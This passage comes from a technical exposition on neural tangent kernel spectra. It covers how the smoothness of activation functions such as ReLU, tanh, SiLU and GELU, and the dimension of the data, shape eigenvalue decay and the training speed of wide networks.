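Knowing the eigenvalues, Velikanov and Yarotsky could predict the whole loss curve late in training. By time t the network has learned frequencies up to about k = t^(1/(d+2q−1)), where the eigenvalue is roughly 1/t. The remaining loss is whatever the target contains above that frequency. If the target jumps along a boundary, as it does when a network must output 1 inside a region and 0 outside, that remainder is proportional to 1/k. The loss then falls as

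L(t) ∝ t^−1/(d+2q−1)

With ReLU, the loss after training time t in d dimensions scales as t^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it takes 8 times as much training in two dimensions and 2,048 times as much in ten. With squared ReLU, halving the loss takes 32 times as much training in two dimensions and 8,192 times as much in ten.

Smoother targets are easier to learn. If the target is itself the output of a random wide ReLU network, the remainder above frequency k is proportional to k^−3, and a ReLU network's loss falls as t^−3/(d+1). Halving the loss then takes only twice the training time in two dimensions and about 13 times in ten. This case also matters for other targets, because an untrained network is itself such a random function, which training has to remove. Holzmüller and Schölpple found by another route that this starting function has essentially 3/2 derivatives on S¹ and S², which corresponds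 to the same k^−3 remainder.

Velikanov and Yarotsky tested these predictions on networks of 3,000 hidden units trained on 10,000 points from a mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, in two and four dimensions. Both the eigenvalues and the loss followed the predicted power laws. The eigenvalues began to follow their power law later in higher dimensions, consistent with the ten-dimensional row of the table above.

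They also tested the mean-field regime, which lies outside the kernel regime. It scales a wide network differently, so the weights move substantially and the kernel changes during training. In four dimensions, they computed the kernel's eigenvalues at several points in training and compared their decay with the predicted exponent of 1+1/d, or 5/4. According to their analysis, this exponent holds for any sufficiently smooth and rapidly decaying distribution of weights. Training can move the units' kinks and change their sizes, which alters the constant factor in the decay, but the kernel keeps its sharp peak where two inputs coincide as long as the kinks remain smoothly spread over the input space.

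## Tanh, SiLU and GELU

Tanh, SiLU and GELU have no jump in any derivative, so their smoothness order is infinite and their NTK eigenvalues fall faster than any power of the frequency k. Rates as different as exp(−√k) and 2^−k fit that description, and the actual rate depends on how the activation function behaves at complex inputs and on the pre-activation scale.

### Faster than any power

Each derivative of the NNGP kernel Σₖ cₖ²ρᵏ in ρ replaces φ with φ′. After n derivatives, setting ρ = 1 gives

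Σₖ k(k−1)···(k−n+1) · cₖ² = the average of φ⁽ⁿ⁾(Z)² over a standard normal Z

For ReLU, the right side is 1/2 when n = 1 and infinite when n = 2, because the second derivative is a spike at zero. For tanh, the right side is finite for every n, so the sum on the left converges for every n, and cₖ² must fall faster than any inverse power of k. The NTK multiplies each term by only 1 + k, and the eigenvalue at frequency k depends only on the terms from k upward, so the eigenvalues also fall faster than any inverse power of k.

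Holzmüller and Schölpple prove this at every depth. They also prove that none of the eigenvalues is zero if the network has biases and φ is not a polynomial. Without biases there can be gaps. Tanh is an odd function, so a tanh network without biases produces only odd functions, however deep it is. GELU is x/2 plus an even function, so with one hidden layer and no biases it has the same gap as ReLU: every odd degree from 3 upward has eigenvalue zero. The same is true of SiLU, which equals x/2 + (x/2)·tanh(x/2). (Holzmüller and Schölpple's table of activation functions lists SiLU's odd part only as infinitely smooth, but it is exactly x/2.)

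Polynomial activation functions are the limiting case, with only finitely many nonzero eigenvalues. If φ has degree m, a network with h hidden layers can produce only polynomials of degree up to m^h. On the circle, a network with a quadratic activation function, biases and one hidden layer can produce frequencies 0, 1 and 2, for a total of five patterns. With ten hidden layers, it can reach frequency 1,024. Depth therefore enlarges the function space of a polynomial network but does not change that of a ReLU network. Holzmüller and Schölpple leave open whether tanh and GELU resemble polynomials or ReLU in this respect.

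The gap affects training. Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2019), in *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets*, showed that with a quadratic activation function and n training points, the kernel matrix has a zero eigenvalue if the data span no more than about √n dimensions, so in the kernel regime the network cannot fit some patterns of labels. For tanh and SiLU, they found extremely small eigenvalues when the data have very low dimension.

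### Tanh and SiLU: how far to the nearest pole

Near zero, the Hermite polynomial h_p behaves like a wave of frequency √p. The p-th Hermite coefficient is therefore roughly the Fourier transform of φ at frequency √p, with a Gaussian factor that keeps the integral finite. If φ is analytic, one can move the integration path a distance b off the real line into the complex plane, which produces a factor of exp(−b√p). The path can move until it meets a singularity of φ.

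The function tanh z = sinh z/cosh z is singular where cosh z is zero. The nearest such points are z = ±iπ/2, so b can be as large as π/2. Ignoring powers of p, the Hermite coefficients then fall as exp(−(π/2)√p), and their squares, which enter the kernel, fall as exp(−π√p).

If an activation function has derivatives of every order but is not analytic, its Hermite coefficients fall faster than any power of p and more slowly than exp(−c√p) for every positive c. If they fell as fast as exp(−c√p) for some positive c, the Hermite series would converge at complex inputs close to the real line, and its sum would be analytic.

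Murray and colleagues proved the following rates for the NTK of a network with one hidden layer. The Gaussian activation function is a bell curve with variance τ². Without biases, the ReLU and Gaussian rates apply only to even powers and degrees.

| Activation function | Coefficient of ρᵖ | Eigenvalue at degree k on S^d |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | of order p^(−3/2) | of order k^−(d+1) |
| tanh | at most of order exp(−(π/2)√(p−1)) | at most of order k^(−d+1/2) · exp(−(π/2)√k) |
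| Gaussian | of order p^(1/2) · (τ²+1)^−p | at most of order k^(−d+1) · (τ²+1)^−k |

Both tanh entries are upper bounds, so a tanh network in the kernel regime learns high frequencies at least this slowly. It probably learns them even more slowly, because the exponent in the coefficient bound is only half the one from the pole argument. The coefficient shares that Murray and colleagues published also suggest this, although two coefficients so early in the series are weak evidence. From p = 3 to p = 5, tanh's NTK coefficient falls by a factor of 3.8, compared with 3.2 under the pole estimate (including the NTK's factor of 1 + p) and 2.5 under the formula in the bound.

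The bound on the eigenvalues is even looser. On the circle, the power ρᵖ contributes to frequency k with a weight of about exp(−k²/(2p)). The product of this weight and exp(−π√p) peaks near p = (k²/π)^(2/3), which is well above k when k is large, and the eigenvalues therefore fall roughly as exp(−3.2·k^(2/3)). This heuristic estimate places the eigenvalue decay for tanh between a power law and a true exponential.

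SiLU, z/(1 + e^−z), and the logistic sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), both have poles at z = ±iπ, twice as far from the real line as tanh's. SiLU's squared Hermite coefficients therefore fall as exp(−2π√p). Takhanov (2024), in *Multi-layer random features and the approximation power of neural networks*, computed spectra for tanh and the sigmoid numerically and thought they looked exponential, but called the evidence indecisive. The pole argument implies that both fall a little more slowly than an exponential, a difference that would be hard to see on a plot.

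The pre-activation scale can reverse the order of tanh and SiLU. When pre-activations have standard deviation σ, the poles' distance from the real axis is divided by σ. SiLU at σ = 2 has its poles in the same place as tanh at σ = 1, and at larger σ they are closer to the axis.

### The GELU kernel

GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It has no singularity at any finite point, so the path of integration can move any distance into the complex plane. But GELU grows roughly as exp(y²/2) along the imaginary axis, at z = iy, which limits how far moving the path helps and therefore how fast the coefficients decay. Balancing the two effects shows that the coefficients fall geometrically. The exact rate follows from the kernel, which has a closed form.

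Take pre-activations u and v with variance 1 and correlation ρ. The first step is the average of Φ(u)Φ(v). Since Φ(u) is the probability that an independent standard normal X falls below u, this average is the probability that X < u and Y < v, where Y is a second independent normal. The differences X − u and Y − v each have variance 2, and their covariance is ρ, so their correlation is ρ/2. The probability that two such variables are both negative is

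P(ρ) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ/2)/(2π)

The arcsine formula that Lee and colleagues give for the error function, erf, leads to the same expression, because Φ(z) = ½(1 + erf(z/√2)).

The second step brings in the factors u and v. For Gaussian variables, integration by parts turns the average of u·F(u, v) into the average of ∂F/∂u plus ρ times the average of ∂F/∂v. Applying this rule to the factor u and then to the factor v leaves four terms, two of which cancel. The other two are ρ times the average of Φ(u)Φ(v), and the average of g(u)g(v), where g = Φ′ is the normal density. The second of these is just P′(ρ), so the kernel is

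K(ρ) = ρP(ρ) + P′(ρ) = ρ/4 + ρ·arcsin(ρ/2)/(2π) + 1/(2π√(4−ρ²))

At ρ = 0 this equals 1/(4π), the square of GELU's average, as it should for independent inputs. *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) had derived the GELU kernel for inputs of any length by solving a differential equation, and compared it with random networks 3,000 units wide. Its longer formula reduces to the expression above when both pre-activation variances are 1.

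The kernel's singularities at ρ = ±2 determine how fast its eigenvalues decay, although no two inputs can have such a correlation. On the circle, ρ = cos θ, and the eigenvalue at frequency k is the Fourier coefficient of K(cos θ). Shifting the integral over θ a distance y into the complex plane gives a factor of e^(−ky). Along the imaginary axis, cos(iy) = cosh y, so the shift reaches a singularity when cosh y = 2, or e^y = 2 + √3. The eigenvalues therefore shrink by a factor of about 3.73 per unit increase in k. The NTK, K + ρK′, has the same singularities and so the same decay rate. The rate is also the same on higher-dimensional spheres, apart from powers of k.

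Summing the power series gives the NTK eigenvalues on the circle for one hidden layer without biases, where only even frequencies matter:

| Frequency k | ReLU | GELU | GELU's drop per degree since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0788 | 0.0752 | |
| 4 | 0.00856 | 0.00231 | 5.71 |
| 6 | 0.00323 | 0.000143 | 4.02 |
| 8 | 0.00171 | 9.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.79 |
| 10 | 0.00106 | 7.20 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.72 |
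| 12 | 0.000728 | 5.29 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.69 |

The drop is slightly below 3.73 because the NTK eigenvalues also include a factor that grows as √k, whose effect fades at higher frequencies. The two activation functions differ by 5% at frequency 2 and by a factor of nearly 14,000 at frequency 12. A ReLU network takes 74 times as long to learn frequency 10 as frequency 2, and a GELU network takes about 104,000 times as long.

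These numbers agree with the bounds for the Gaussian activation function. GELU is closely related to that function because its second derivative is (2 − z²)g(z). GELU's NTK coefficients fall as p^(1/2)·2^−p, the Gaussian rate with τ = 1. For coefficients of that form, Murray and colleagues prove that the eigenvalues shrink by a factor of between 2 and 4 per degree. Takhanov's bound for the NNGP kernel of exp(−z²/2) also gives a factor of at least 2. That kernel is exactly 1/√(4−ρ²), so its true factor is also 3.73.

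GELU's eigenvalues thus fall exponentially in k, while those of tanh are estimated to fall more slowly, with k^(2/3) in the exponent. At high enough frequencies, tanh has the larger eigenvalues and tanh networks learn faster, even though both functions are analytic.

### GELU with large pre-activations

The same derivation works when the pre-activations have variance σ². The correlation between X − u and Y − v becomes σ²ρ/(1+σ²), so

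P(ρ) = 1/4 + arcsin(σ²ρ/(1+σ²))/(2π)

and the kernel is

K(ρ) = σ²ρ·P(ρ) + σ⁴ · [1 + ρ²(1−σ²)/(1+σ²)] / (2π√((1+σ²)² − σ⁴ρ²))

This again matches Tsuchida and colleagues' formula for inputs of equal length. The singularity is now at ρ = 1 + 1/σ², which approaches 1 as the pre-activations grow.

| Standard deviation σ | Singularity at ρ = | Drop in eigenvalue per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 202 |
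| 1 | 2 | 3.73 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 1.0001 | 1.014 |

At σ = 0.1, GELU is nearly a quadratic polynomial over the range of its inputs. From degree 4 upward, each even degree's eigenvalue is tens of thousands of times smaller than the previous even degree's, so the network can barely learn anything above degree 2. At σ = 100, the exponential factor alone would take about 50 degrees to halve the eigenvalues. At low frequencies, they fall because of the same power law as ReLU's.

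This is because GELU(σz)/σ = zΦ(σz), which is ReLU with its corner rounded off over a width of about 1/σ. The rounding has little effect on patterns that vary slowly compared with this width. The ReLU NTK has a sharp peak because it depends on |θ|. For large σ, the GELU NTK instead has terms in √(θ² + 2/σ²), which is close to |θ| when |θ| is much larger than 1/σ but is smooth at zero.

Taking the Fourier transform of these terms gives the approximate ratio of GELU's eigenvalue to ReLU's on the circle. For σ = 10:

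| Frequency k | GELU eigenvalue / ReLU eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 0.76 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.0002 |

At frequency 10 the GELU network is slightly faster, because GELU's slope rises a little above 1 before settling at 1. The ratio falls to one half at a frequency of about 2.6σ, which is 26 here. A GELU network with large pre-activations therefore behaves like a ReLU network up to a crossover frequency proportional to σ, and its eigenvalues fall exponentially only above that frequency.

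Tsuchida and colleagues found the same limit when they asked how large the initial weights must be to keep a signal's average squared size unchanged from one layer to the next. For ReLU, the required weight scale is √2, or about 1.414, for every input. For GELU, it falls as the input gets longer, from 1.59 at length 0.5 to 1.47 at length 1 and 1.42 at length 5.

On spheres of higher dimension, the crossover comes at a similar or higher degree, and far more patterns lie below it. On S^10, more than 300 million patterns have degree 25 or lower. With σ = 10, the difference between GELU and ReLU would affect what a network could learn only if the dataset were enormous. The smoothness order describes the eigenvalues only in the limit of large k, and its definition doesn't specify how large k must be.

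### The first few coefficients

At the other end of the spectrum, the smoothness order explains very little. For a network with one hidden layer, pre-activations of variance 1 and no hidden biases, Murray and colleagues calculated what share of the sum of the NTK's power-series coefficients comes from the first few. The corresponding figures for GELU come from the kernel above.

| Activation function | Constant term | Up to ρ | Up to ρ² | Up to ρ⁵ |
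|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 43.9% | 77.3% | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| GELU | 44.9% | 79.3% | 97.7% | 99.5% |
| tanh | 41.4% | 91.5% | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Sigmoid | 91.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | nearly 100% |
| Gaussian | 95.8% | 95.8% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The first two coefficients make up 77% of the total for ReLU and 91% for tanh. By this measure GELU is much closer to ReLU than to tanh, although GELU and tanh are both analytic and ReLU has a kink. The sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled copy of tanh, but the two differ greatly, mostly because of the constant term. Murray and colleagues add an output bias that brings the average squared signal up to 1, which makes the constant term equal to 1 minus the variance of the activation function's output. The sigmoid's output varies little, so its constant term is about 0.96, against 0.61 for tanh.

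These are shares of power-series coefficients, not of eigenvalues. A term such as ρ² contributes to degree 0 as well as degree 2, and the coefficient of ρ is spread over all the patterns of degree 1. But the coefficients still show how nearly linear a kernel is. Tanh is close to a straight line around zero, so the constant and linear terms make up over 90% of its total. Murray and colleagues computed NTK spectra for networks 500 units wide and found tanh closer than ReLU to a linear network.

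The tail matters mainly for pairs of inputs that are nearly the same. Murray and colleagues report that the first 50 coefficients reproduce the ReLU kernel to machine precision when the correlation between two inputs is below 0.5 in absolute value, a range they consider more realistic. The approximation becomes poor only as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. A dataset without close neighbors therefore contains little information about the part of the spectrum where smoothness matters.

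### Measured spectra

Holzmüller and Schölpple computed eigenvalues numerically on S² for pre-activations of moderate size. When they removed the biases, GELU's eigenvalues at odd degrees from 3 upward disappeared, because GELU is the sum of x/2 and an even function.

Velikanov and Yarotsky compared ReLU with the error function (erf), which is smooth and S-shaped like tanh. They note that their theory of power laws does not cover smooth activation functions. In their experiment, erf's eigenvalues fell much faster than ReLU's, with the n-th largest decaying approximately as e^(−an).

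With pre-activations of variance 1, the NNGP kernel of erf is (2/π)·arcsin(2ρ/3), where ρ is the correlation between the pre-activations of two inputs. This kernel is singular at ρ = 3/2. On a d-dimensional sphere, its eigenvalues shrink by a factor of 2.62 per degree, somewhat less steeply than GELU's. The number of eigenvalues up to degree k grows as k^d, so the nth largest eigenvalue decays as exp(−c·n^(1/d)). A pure exponential in n is therefore exact only for one-dimensional data and overstates the decay in higher dimensions.

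Velikanov and Yarotsky also expanded their targets, which were random functions drawn from wide networks, in the eigenfunctions of each kernel. They found almost identical coefficients for ReLU and erf, and take this to mean that the late eigenfunctions oscillate rapidly whatever the kernel. This is a theorem for data on a sphere. Their data were not on a sphere, so the result suggests that the activation function acts mainly through the eigenvalues for such data too.

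Takhanov measured NNGP spectra on S² with 20,000 random points and 20,000 random units. On a logarithmic plot of eigenvalue against rank, ReLU's line had a slope of −2.7 to −2.9. Takhanov expected −1.5 and attributed the difference to having too few accurate eigenvalues. But a slope of −1.5 corresponds to the k^−3 eigenvalue decay of ReLU's NTK. The NNGP kernel is smoother, and Holzmüller and Schölpple's theorem gives k^−5 for it, or a slope of −2.5, which is much closer to the measurement.

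Takhanov's training experiments are harder to reconcile with the theory. The targets were random spherical harmonics of a single degree k. When Takhanov trained only the output weights by linear regression, ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid approximated these targets better than the Gaussian and cosine, in line with their larger eigenvalues. Takhanov then trained all the weights of networks with 256 or 1,024 hidden units, using the Adam optimizer. On S², the order reversed. The ReLU network learned nothing from degree 10 upward and the cosine network learned nothing from degree 14, but the Gaussian network made progress on every degree tested, up to 21. According to the NTK's eigenvalues, the Gaussian network should have done far worse than the ReLU network.

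Takhanov attributes the reversal to finite width, and networks this narrow, trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, are far from the kernel regime. Growth in the weights during training could explain the reversal. The Gaussian kernel's singularity also lies at ρ = 1 + 1/σ², so larger weights would raise σ and move the singularity toward 1. The eigenvalues at high degrees would then fall much less steeply than they did at the start. Testing this explanation would require the sizes of the trained weights, which Takhanov did not report.

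## Points on a circle and photographs: when the data make smoothness matter

The decay rates so far apply to inputs that fill a sphere or some other region. A training set has only n points, so its kernel matrix has n eigenvalues, which depend on where the points lie. The smoothness of the activation function changes the smallest eigenvalues by many orders of magnitude when the points lie on a circle, but much less when they are photographs, which vary in many more directions.

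### The eigenvalue that limits training

Panigrahi and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer of m units and, for most of their results, trained only that layer. The output weights aₖ keep their random starting values. The inputs have length 1 and the hidden weights wₖ start as standard normal numbers, so the pre-activations have variance 1. The gradient Gram matrix G has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = (xᵢ·xⱼ) · (1/m) Σₖ aₖ² φ′(wₖ·xᵢ) φ′(wₖ·xⱼ)

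This is the first layer's share of the NTK, evaluated at the training points. As before, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt). Random labels have some component along every eigenvector, so a network can't fit them all until the error has shrunk even along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Labels that vary slowly across the data may have almost no component along the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, in which case the smallest eigenvalue hardly affects how fast the network fits them.

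The smallest eigenvalue, λ, also affects how wide the network must be for the theory to apply. An earlier theorem for ReLU, which Panigrahi and colleagues build on, guarantees that each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2. The theorem requires a width of order n⁶/λ⁴, so halving λ multiplies the required width by 16.

The average eigenvalue is of order 1 for any reasonable activation function, so a tiny smallest eigenvalue means that the network learns some patterns far more slowly than others, not that it learns everything slowly.

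The bounds for activation functions with a kink assume that every input is separated by at least δ from the line through the origin and any other input. This excludes near-duplicates and near-opposites.

| Activation function | Assumption about the data | Smallest eigenvalue of G |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | separation δ | at least of order δ^1.5/(log n)^1.5 |
| ELU with α = 1 | separation δ | at least of order δ³/(n⁸ log n) |
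| Polynomial of degree p | they span at most about n^(1/p) dimensions | 0 |
| tanh | they span d′ dimensions, at most about (log n)^0.75 | at most exp(−c·n^(1/(2d′))) |

(The n⁸ corrects the n⁷ in the conference version.) The tanh bound holds for every eigenvalue from about the (n/d′)-th onward, not only the last. If the data span two dimensions, that is about half of them.

### Canceling a polynomial

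The proof for smooth activation functions starts with polynomials. Suppose φ′ is a polynomial of degree p. The gradient of a unit at input x is proportional to φ′(w·x)·x, so it is a polynomial of degree p + 1 in the coordinates of x. Different units have different weights w, but all their gradients are linear combinations of the same monomials, and there are roughly p^d′/d′! of them in d′ dimensions.

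If there are more training points than monomials, there are numbers ζ₁, …, ζₙ, not all zero, such that Σᵢ ζᵢq(xᵢ) = 0 for every monomial q. For example, on evenly spaced points on a line, the pattern 1, −2, 1 cancels every straight line and 1, −3, 3, −1 cancels every quadratic. Multiplying each unit's gradients at the training points by the same numbers and adding them also gives zero. To first order, no change to the hidden weights can therefore move the network's outputs along the pattern ζ, so ζ has eigenvalue zero.

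A polynomial can approximate the slope of tanh. The Taylor series around zero converges only for pre-activations below π/2 in size, and random pre-activations are often larger, so Panigrahi and colleagues use Chebyshev polynomials for networks of moderate width and Hermite polynomials for very wide ones. In the Hermite case, a polynomial of degree p leaves an error of about exp(−c√p), because the Hermite coefficients of tanh decay at that rate. With n points, one can cancel every polynomial up to a degree of about n^(1/d′). Substituting this degree for p gives the bound in the table.

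A kink in the activation function prevents the cancellation. For any training input, some random units have their corner next to it and away from all the other inputs. A small change to the weights of such a ReLU unit flips its slope at that input from 0 to 1 without changing its slope at the others, so a combination of gradients that canceled before the flip no longer does. For ELU with α = 1, where only the second derivative jumps, Panigrahi and colleagues apply the same argument to the derivative of the combination with respect to the weights.

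### What dimension does to the bounds

The tanh bound weakens quickly as the dimension grows. With 10,000 points and the unknown constant c set to 1, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ in two dimensions but 0.08 in five, where it is almost uninformative. Five is also about the largest dimension the theorem's assumption allows, since (log 10,000)^0.75 is 5.3.

Panigrahi and colleagues also proved a converse. If the data span at least n^γ dimensions for some constant γ > 0, and a little random noise perturbs every point, the smallest eigenvalue for tanh is at least of order δ^(2/γ)·n^(−3/γ). This is a polynomial bound, like the one for ELU. The noise rules out datasets in which nearly all the points lie in a few dimensions and a handful of stray points supply the rest. (They also found that enough depth removes the problem for tanh.)

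Dimension affects the ReLU bound only through δ, because many points in few dimensions must lie close together. For ReLU networks with both layers trained, Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) showed in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* that the smallest eigenvalue is at least δ² and at most the distance between the two closest points, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the dimension. The upper limit comes from considering a target of +1 at one of these points and −1 at the other.

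For n random points on S^d with d ≥ 2, this puts the smallest eigenvalue between n^(−4/d) and n^(−2/d). With 10,000 points, and ignoring all other factors, the range is 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ on an ordinary sphere, 0.025 to 0.16 on S^10, and 0.7 to 0.8 on S^100. The eigenvalue shrinks as the dataset grows unless the dimension grows at least as fast as log n. Earlier work, such as *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) on deep ReLU networks, had to assume such growth. Panigrahi and colleagues' lower bound of δ^1.5 is better than δ², but it requires a width of order n⁴/δ³, while Karhadkar and colleagues need about n/δ².

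The decay rates of the earlier sections suggest how smoothness and dimension combine. Suppose n points cover S^d evenly with spacing δ, so that n is about δ^−d. Such points can distinguish patterns up to a degree of about 1/δ. The smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is then roughly n times the kernel's eigenvalue at that degree. For an activation function of order s, this is

δ^−d · δ^(d+2s−1) = δ^(2s−1)

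The dimension cancels, leaving the smallest eigenvalue proportional to the spacing δ for ReLU and to δ³ for CELU. For GELU with pre-activations of variance 1, it falls roughly as 3.73^(−1/δ). The table below applies these rules to 10,000 evenly spread points. It omits constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful, and its last row uses the rules well outside the high-degree range they describe.

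| Dimension d | Spacing δ | ReLU | CELU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵⁷⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵⁷ |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Smoothness matters a great deal in one or two dimensions. In ten dimensions, the points are so far apart that the network never has to distinguish close neighbors, and the gap between smooth and non-smooth activations shrinks to about a factor of ten. Random points give smaller eigenvalues than evenly spread ones because some pairs are much closer together than is typical.

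Sahs, Pyle and colleagues (2025), in *The Spectral Bias of Shallow Neural Network Learning*, separate the two influences in another way. They train only the output weights, on inputs in ordinary D-dimensional space. Among all functions that fit the data, training then selects the one with the smallest penalty on high frequencies. They derive this penalty with the Radon transform, the mathematics behind CT scans, because each hidden unit varies in only one direction. If the units are spread evenly over the input space, the architecture contributes a factor of k^(D−1) to the penalty at frequency k, and the ReLU activation contributes k⁴. The whole penalty therefore comes from the activation function when the inputs lie on a line, but in 100 dimensions the architecture contributes k⁹⁹, which grows much faster with frequency than ReLU's k⁴.

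### Ten and fifty points on a circle

Panigrahi and colleagues tested the low-dimensional case with 10 and then 50 equally spaced points on a circle, placed at a random orientation in ten-dimensional space. Each point had a random label of +1 or −1. The networks had a million hidden units, and the researchers trained only the hidden layer, with a learning rate of 0.001. Averaged over five runs, ReLU reached zero training error much faster than ELU, which was faster than tanh and swish (another name for SiLU). ReLU and ELU also had larger eigenvalues at initialization than tanh and swish.

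A million units is far below the width the theorem requires, since n⁶ alone is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ for 50 points. But the eigenvalues and eigenvectors stayed essentially constant during training, so these networks were in the kernel regime.

Ten points spaced evenly around a full circle form five pairs of exact opposites, and without biases, ReLU's missing odd frequencies would have kept it from fitting random labels on them. Since ReLU did fit the labels, the points presumably covered half a circle or carried an extra constant coordinate that acted as a bias. Panigrahi and colleagues do suggest adding such a coordinate to satisfy their separation assumption.

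When the network has biases and the points cover the full circle, the ReLU kernel's smallest eigenvalue for n points is exactly 1/(2n) in the two cases n = 10 and n = 50, which gives 0.05 and 0.01. The average eigenvalue is 0.5. The hardest pattern to learn has labels that alternate between +1 and −1 from one point to the next. For 50 points, this pattern has frequency k = 25, and the previous section's rough estimate of the tanh eigenvalue, exp(−3.2·k^(2/3)), is about 10⁻¹² at that frequency, so a tanh network in the kernel regime could not fit the pattern in any practical amount of training.

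### Ten thousand photographs

Panigrahi and colleagues also tested real data, using 10,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and a network with 100,000 hidden units. The images were well separated, with δ at least 0.1, and their variance was spread over far more than log n dimensions. ReLU again had the largest eigenvalues at initialization. The spectra of ELU and tanh hardly differed, even though ELU has a jump in its second derivative and tanh is analytic. Panigrahi and colleagues think this is probably because the data have enough dimensions for their positive result on tanh to apply.

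A rough calculation shows what replaces smoothness in high dimension. The entries of G are a power series in the correlation ρ between two inputs, in which the coefficient of ρᵖ is p·cₚ². Suppose 10,000 inputs are spread evenly over 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Two different inputs then have a correlation of about 1/√3072, or 0.018, and its square is only 0.0003. The matrix of ρ² is therefore close to the identity, as are those of all higher powers, and each adds its full coefficient to nearly every eigenvalue. The matrix of ρ itself has only 3,072 nonzero eigenvalues, so it adds nothing to the smallest ones. What remains is

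smallest eigenvalue ≈ Σ p·cₚ² over p ≥ 2 = the variance of φ′(Z) for a standard normal Z

This variance measures how much the activation function's slope changes across its inputs. A corner and a gentle bend can contribute equally. Dividing the variance by the average of φ′(Z)², which is the average eigenvalue, removes the effect of the activation function's scale.

| Activation function | s | Variance of the slope | Share of the average squared slope |
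|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0.250 | 50% |
| GELU | ∞ | 0.206 | 45% |
| SiLU | ∞ | 0.129 | 34% |
| tanh | ∞ | 0.098 | 21% |
| ELU with α = 1 | 2 | 0.088 | 13% |

The slope variances put ReLU well ahead of SiLU, tanh and ELU, with ELU and tanh almost level, as in the measured CIFAR-10 spectra. On the circle, ELU beat both tanh and SiLU, which smoothness predicts but slope variance does not. The two experiments therefore seem to depend on different properties of the activation function. Real images are far from evenly spread, so the calculation can at best predict the order of the curves, not their values.

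Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, arrived at the same quantity for activation functions of the form az + b|z|, which have a kink of order 1 whenever b ≠ 0. When the initial weights are scaled so that signals neither fade nor blow up as they pass through the layers, the ratio b²/(a² + b²) determines how fast the NTK's condition number, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, approaches its limit as layers are added. This ratio equals the share in the last column of the table because the function's slope is a + b or a − b with equal probability. The ratio is 1/2 for ReLU and 1 for the absolute value, which does better by this measure although its kink has the same order.

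Panigrahi and colleagues also trained both layers of a network on the CIFAR-10 images, with the cross-entropy loss and random batches of 256. ReLU converged much faster than the other activation functions. But the eigenvalues and eigenvectors changed considerably during training, and the researchers caution that the initial spectra can explain only the first few steps. They add that a different architecture or dataset can reverse the ranking.

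### Skewed data, skewed kernels

Photographs are high-dimensional but lopsided: a few broad features, such as overall brightness, account for much of their variance. Murray and colleagues proved that the kernel inherits this lopsidedness. Write the kernel as Σₚ bₚρᵖ, let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and remove the constant term b₀, which accounts for the large first eigenvalue. What remains has an effective rank of at most

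(effective rank of XXᵀ) · (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …)/b₁

The proof is short. Because every input has length 1, the sum of the kernel matrix's eigenvalues is proportional to b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is at least that of its linear term, b₁XXᵀ. Dividing the sum by the largest eigenvalue of b₁XXᵀ gives the bound.

The bound depends on the activation function only through the second factor, which is small for many common choices. Murray and colleagues put this factor at roughly 1.3 for ReLU, but their published coefficients give 1.7 for ReLU and 1.2 for tanh. The bound requires a linear term, so in a network with one hidden layer and no biases it doesn't cover activation functions that are even, such as the Gaussian, because their b₁ is zero. Murray and colleagues also proved a version for ReLU networks of finite width, in which the width need only grow in proportion to n if the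 initial weights are small enough.

They checked the result on batches of 200 inputs, using networks 500 units wide with PyTorch's default initialization. Some inputs were photographs from Caltech101, which covers about a hundred kinds of object, and others were Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction. Every network had one dominant eigenvalue, which was largest for ReLU and grew with depth. For every activation function they tried, the remaining eigenvalues fell steeply for the photographs and gradually for the noise. They plotted only the first 100 eigenvalues, though, and smoothness should mainly affect the tail.

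Murray and colleagues also bound the tail, for any arrangement of points on the sphere. If the data have rank r and the coefficients bₚ fall as exp(−α√p), the n-th eigenvalue falls roughly as exp(−α′n^(1/(2r))). The exponent is the same as in the tanh theorem, with r in place of d′. For data of rank 200 and n = 10,000, n^(1/(2r)) is 1.02, so the bound is useless for most image datasets. For coefficients that fall as a power of p, the theorem requires a power greater than r + 1. ReLU's power is 3/2, so the theorem never applies to it.

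Rank is a crude measure for photographs because it counts a direction with almost no variance the same as the strongest one. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, use the variances themselves. Let γ₁, γ₂, … be the variances of the data along its principal directions. Their formula, which they call the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz, takes the kernel's eigenfunctions to be products of Hermite polynomials along those directions. A product of degree αᵢ in direction i and total degree ℓ has the eigenvalue

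λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …

where c_ℓ is ℓ! times the kernel's coefficient of ρ^ℓ when the data have length 1. They proved the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and it fitted the measured eigenvalues and eigenfunctions well for several kernels on real image datasets.

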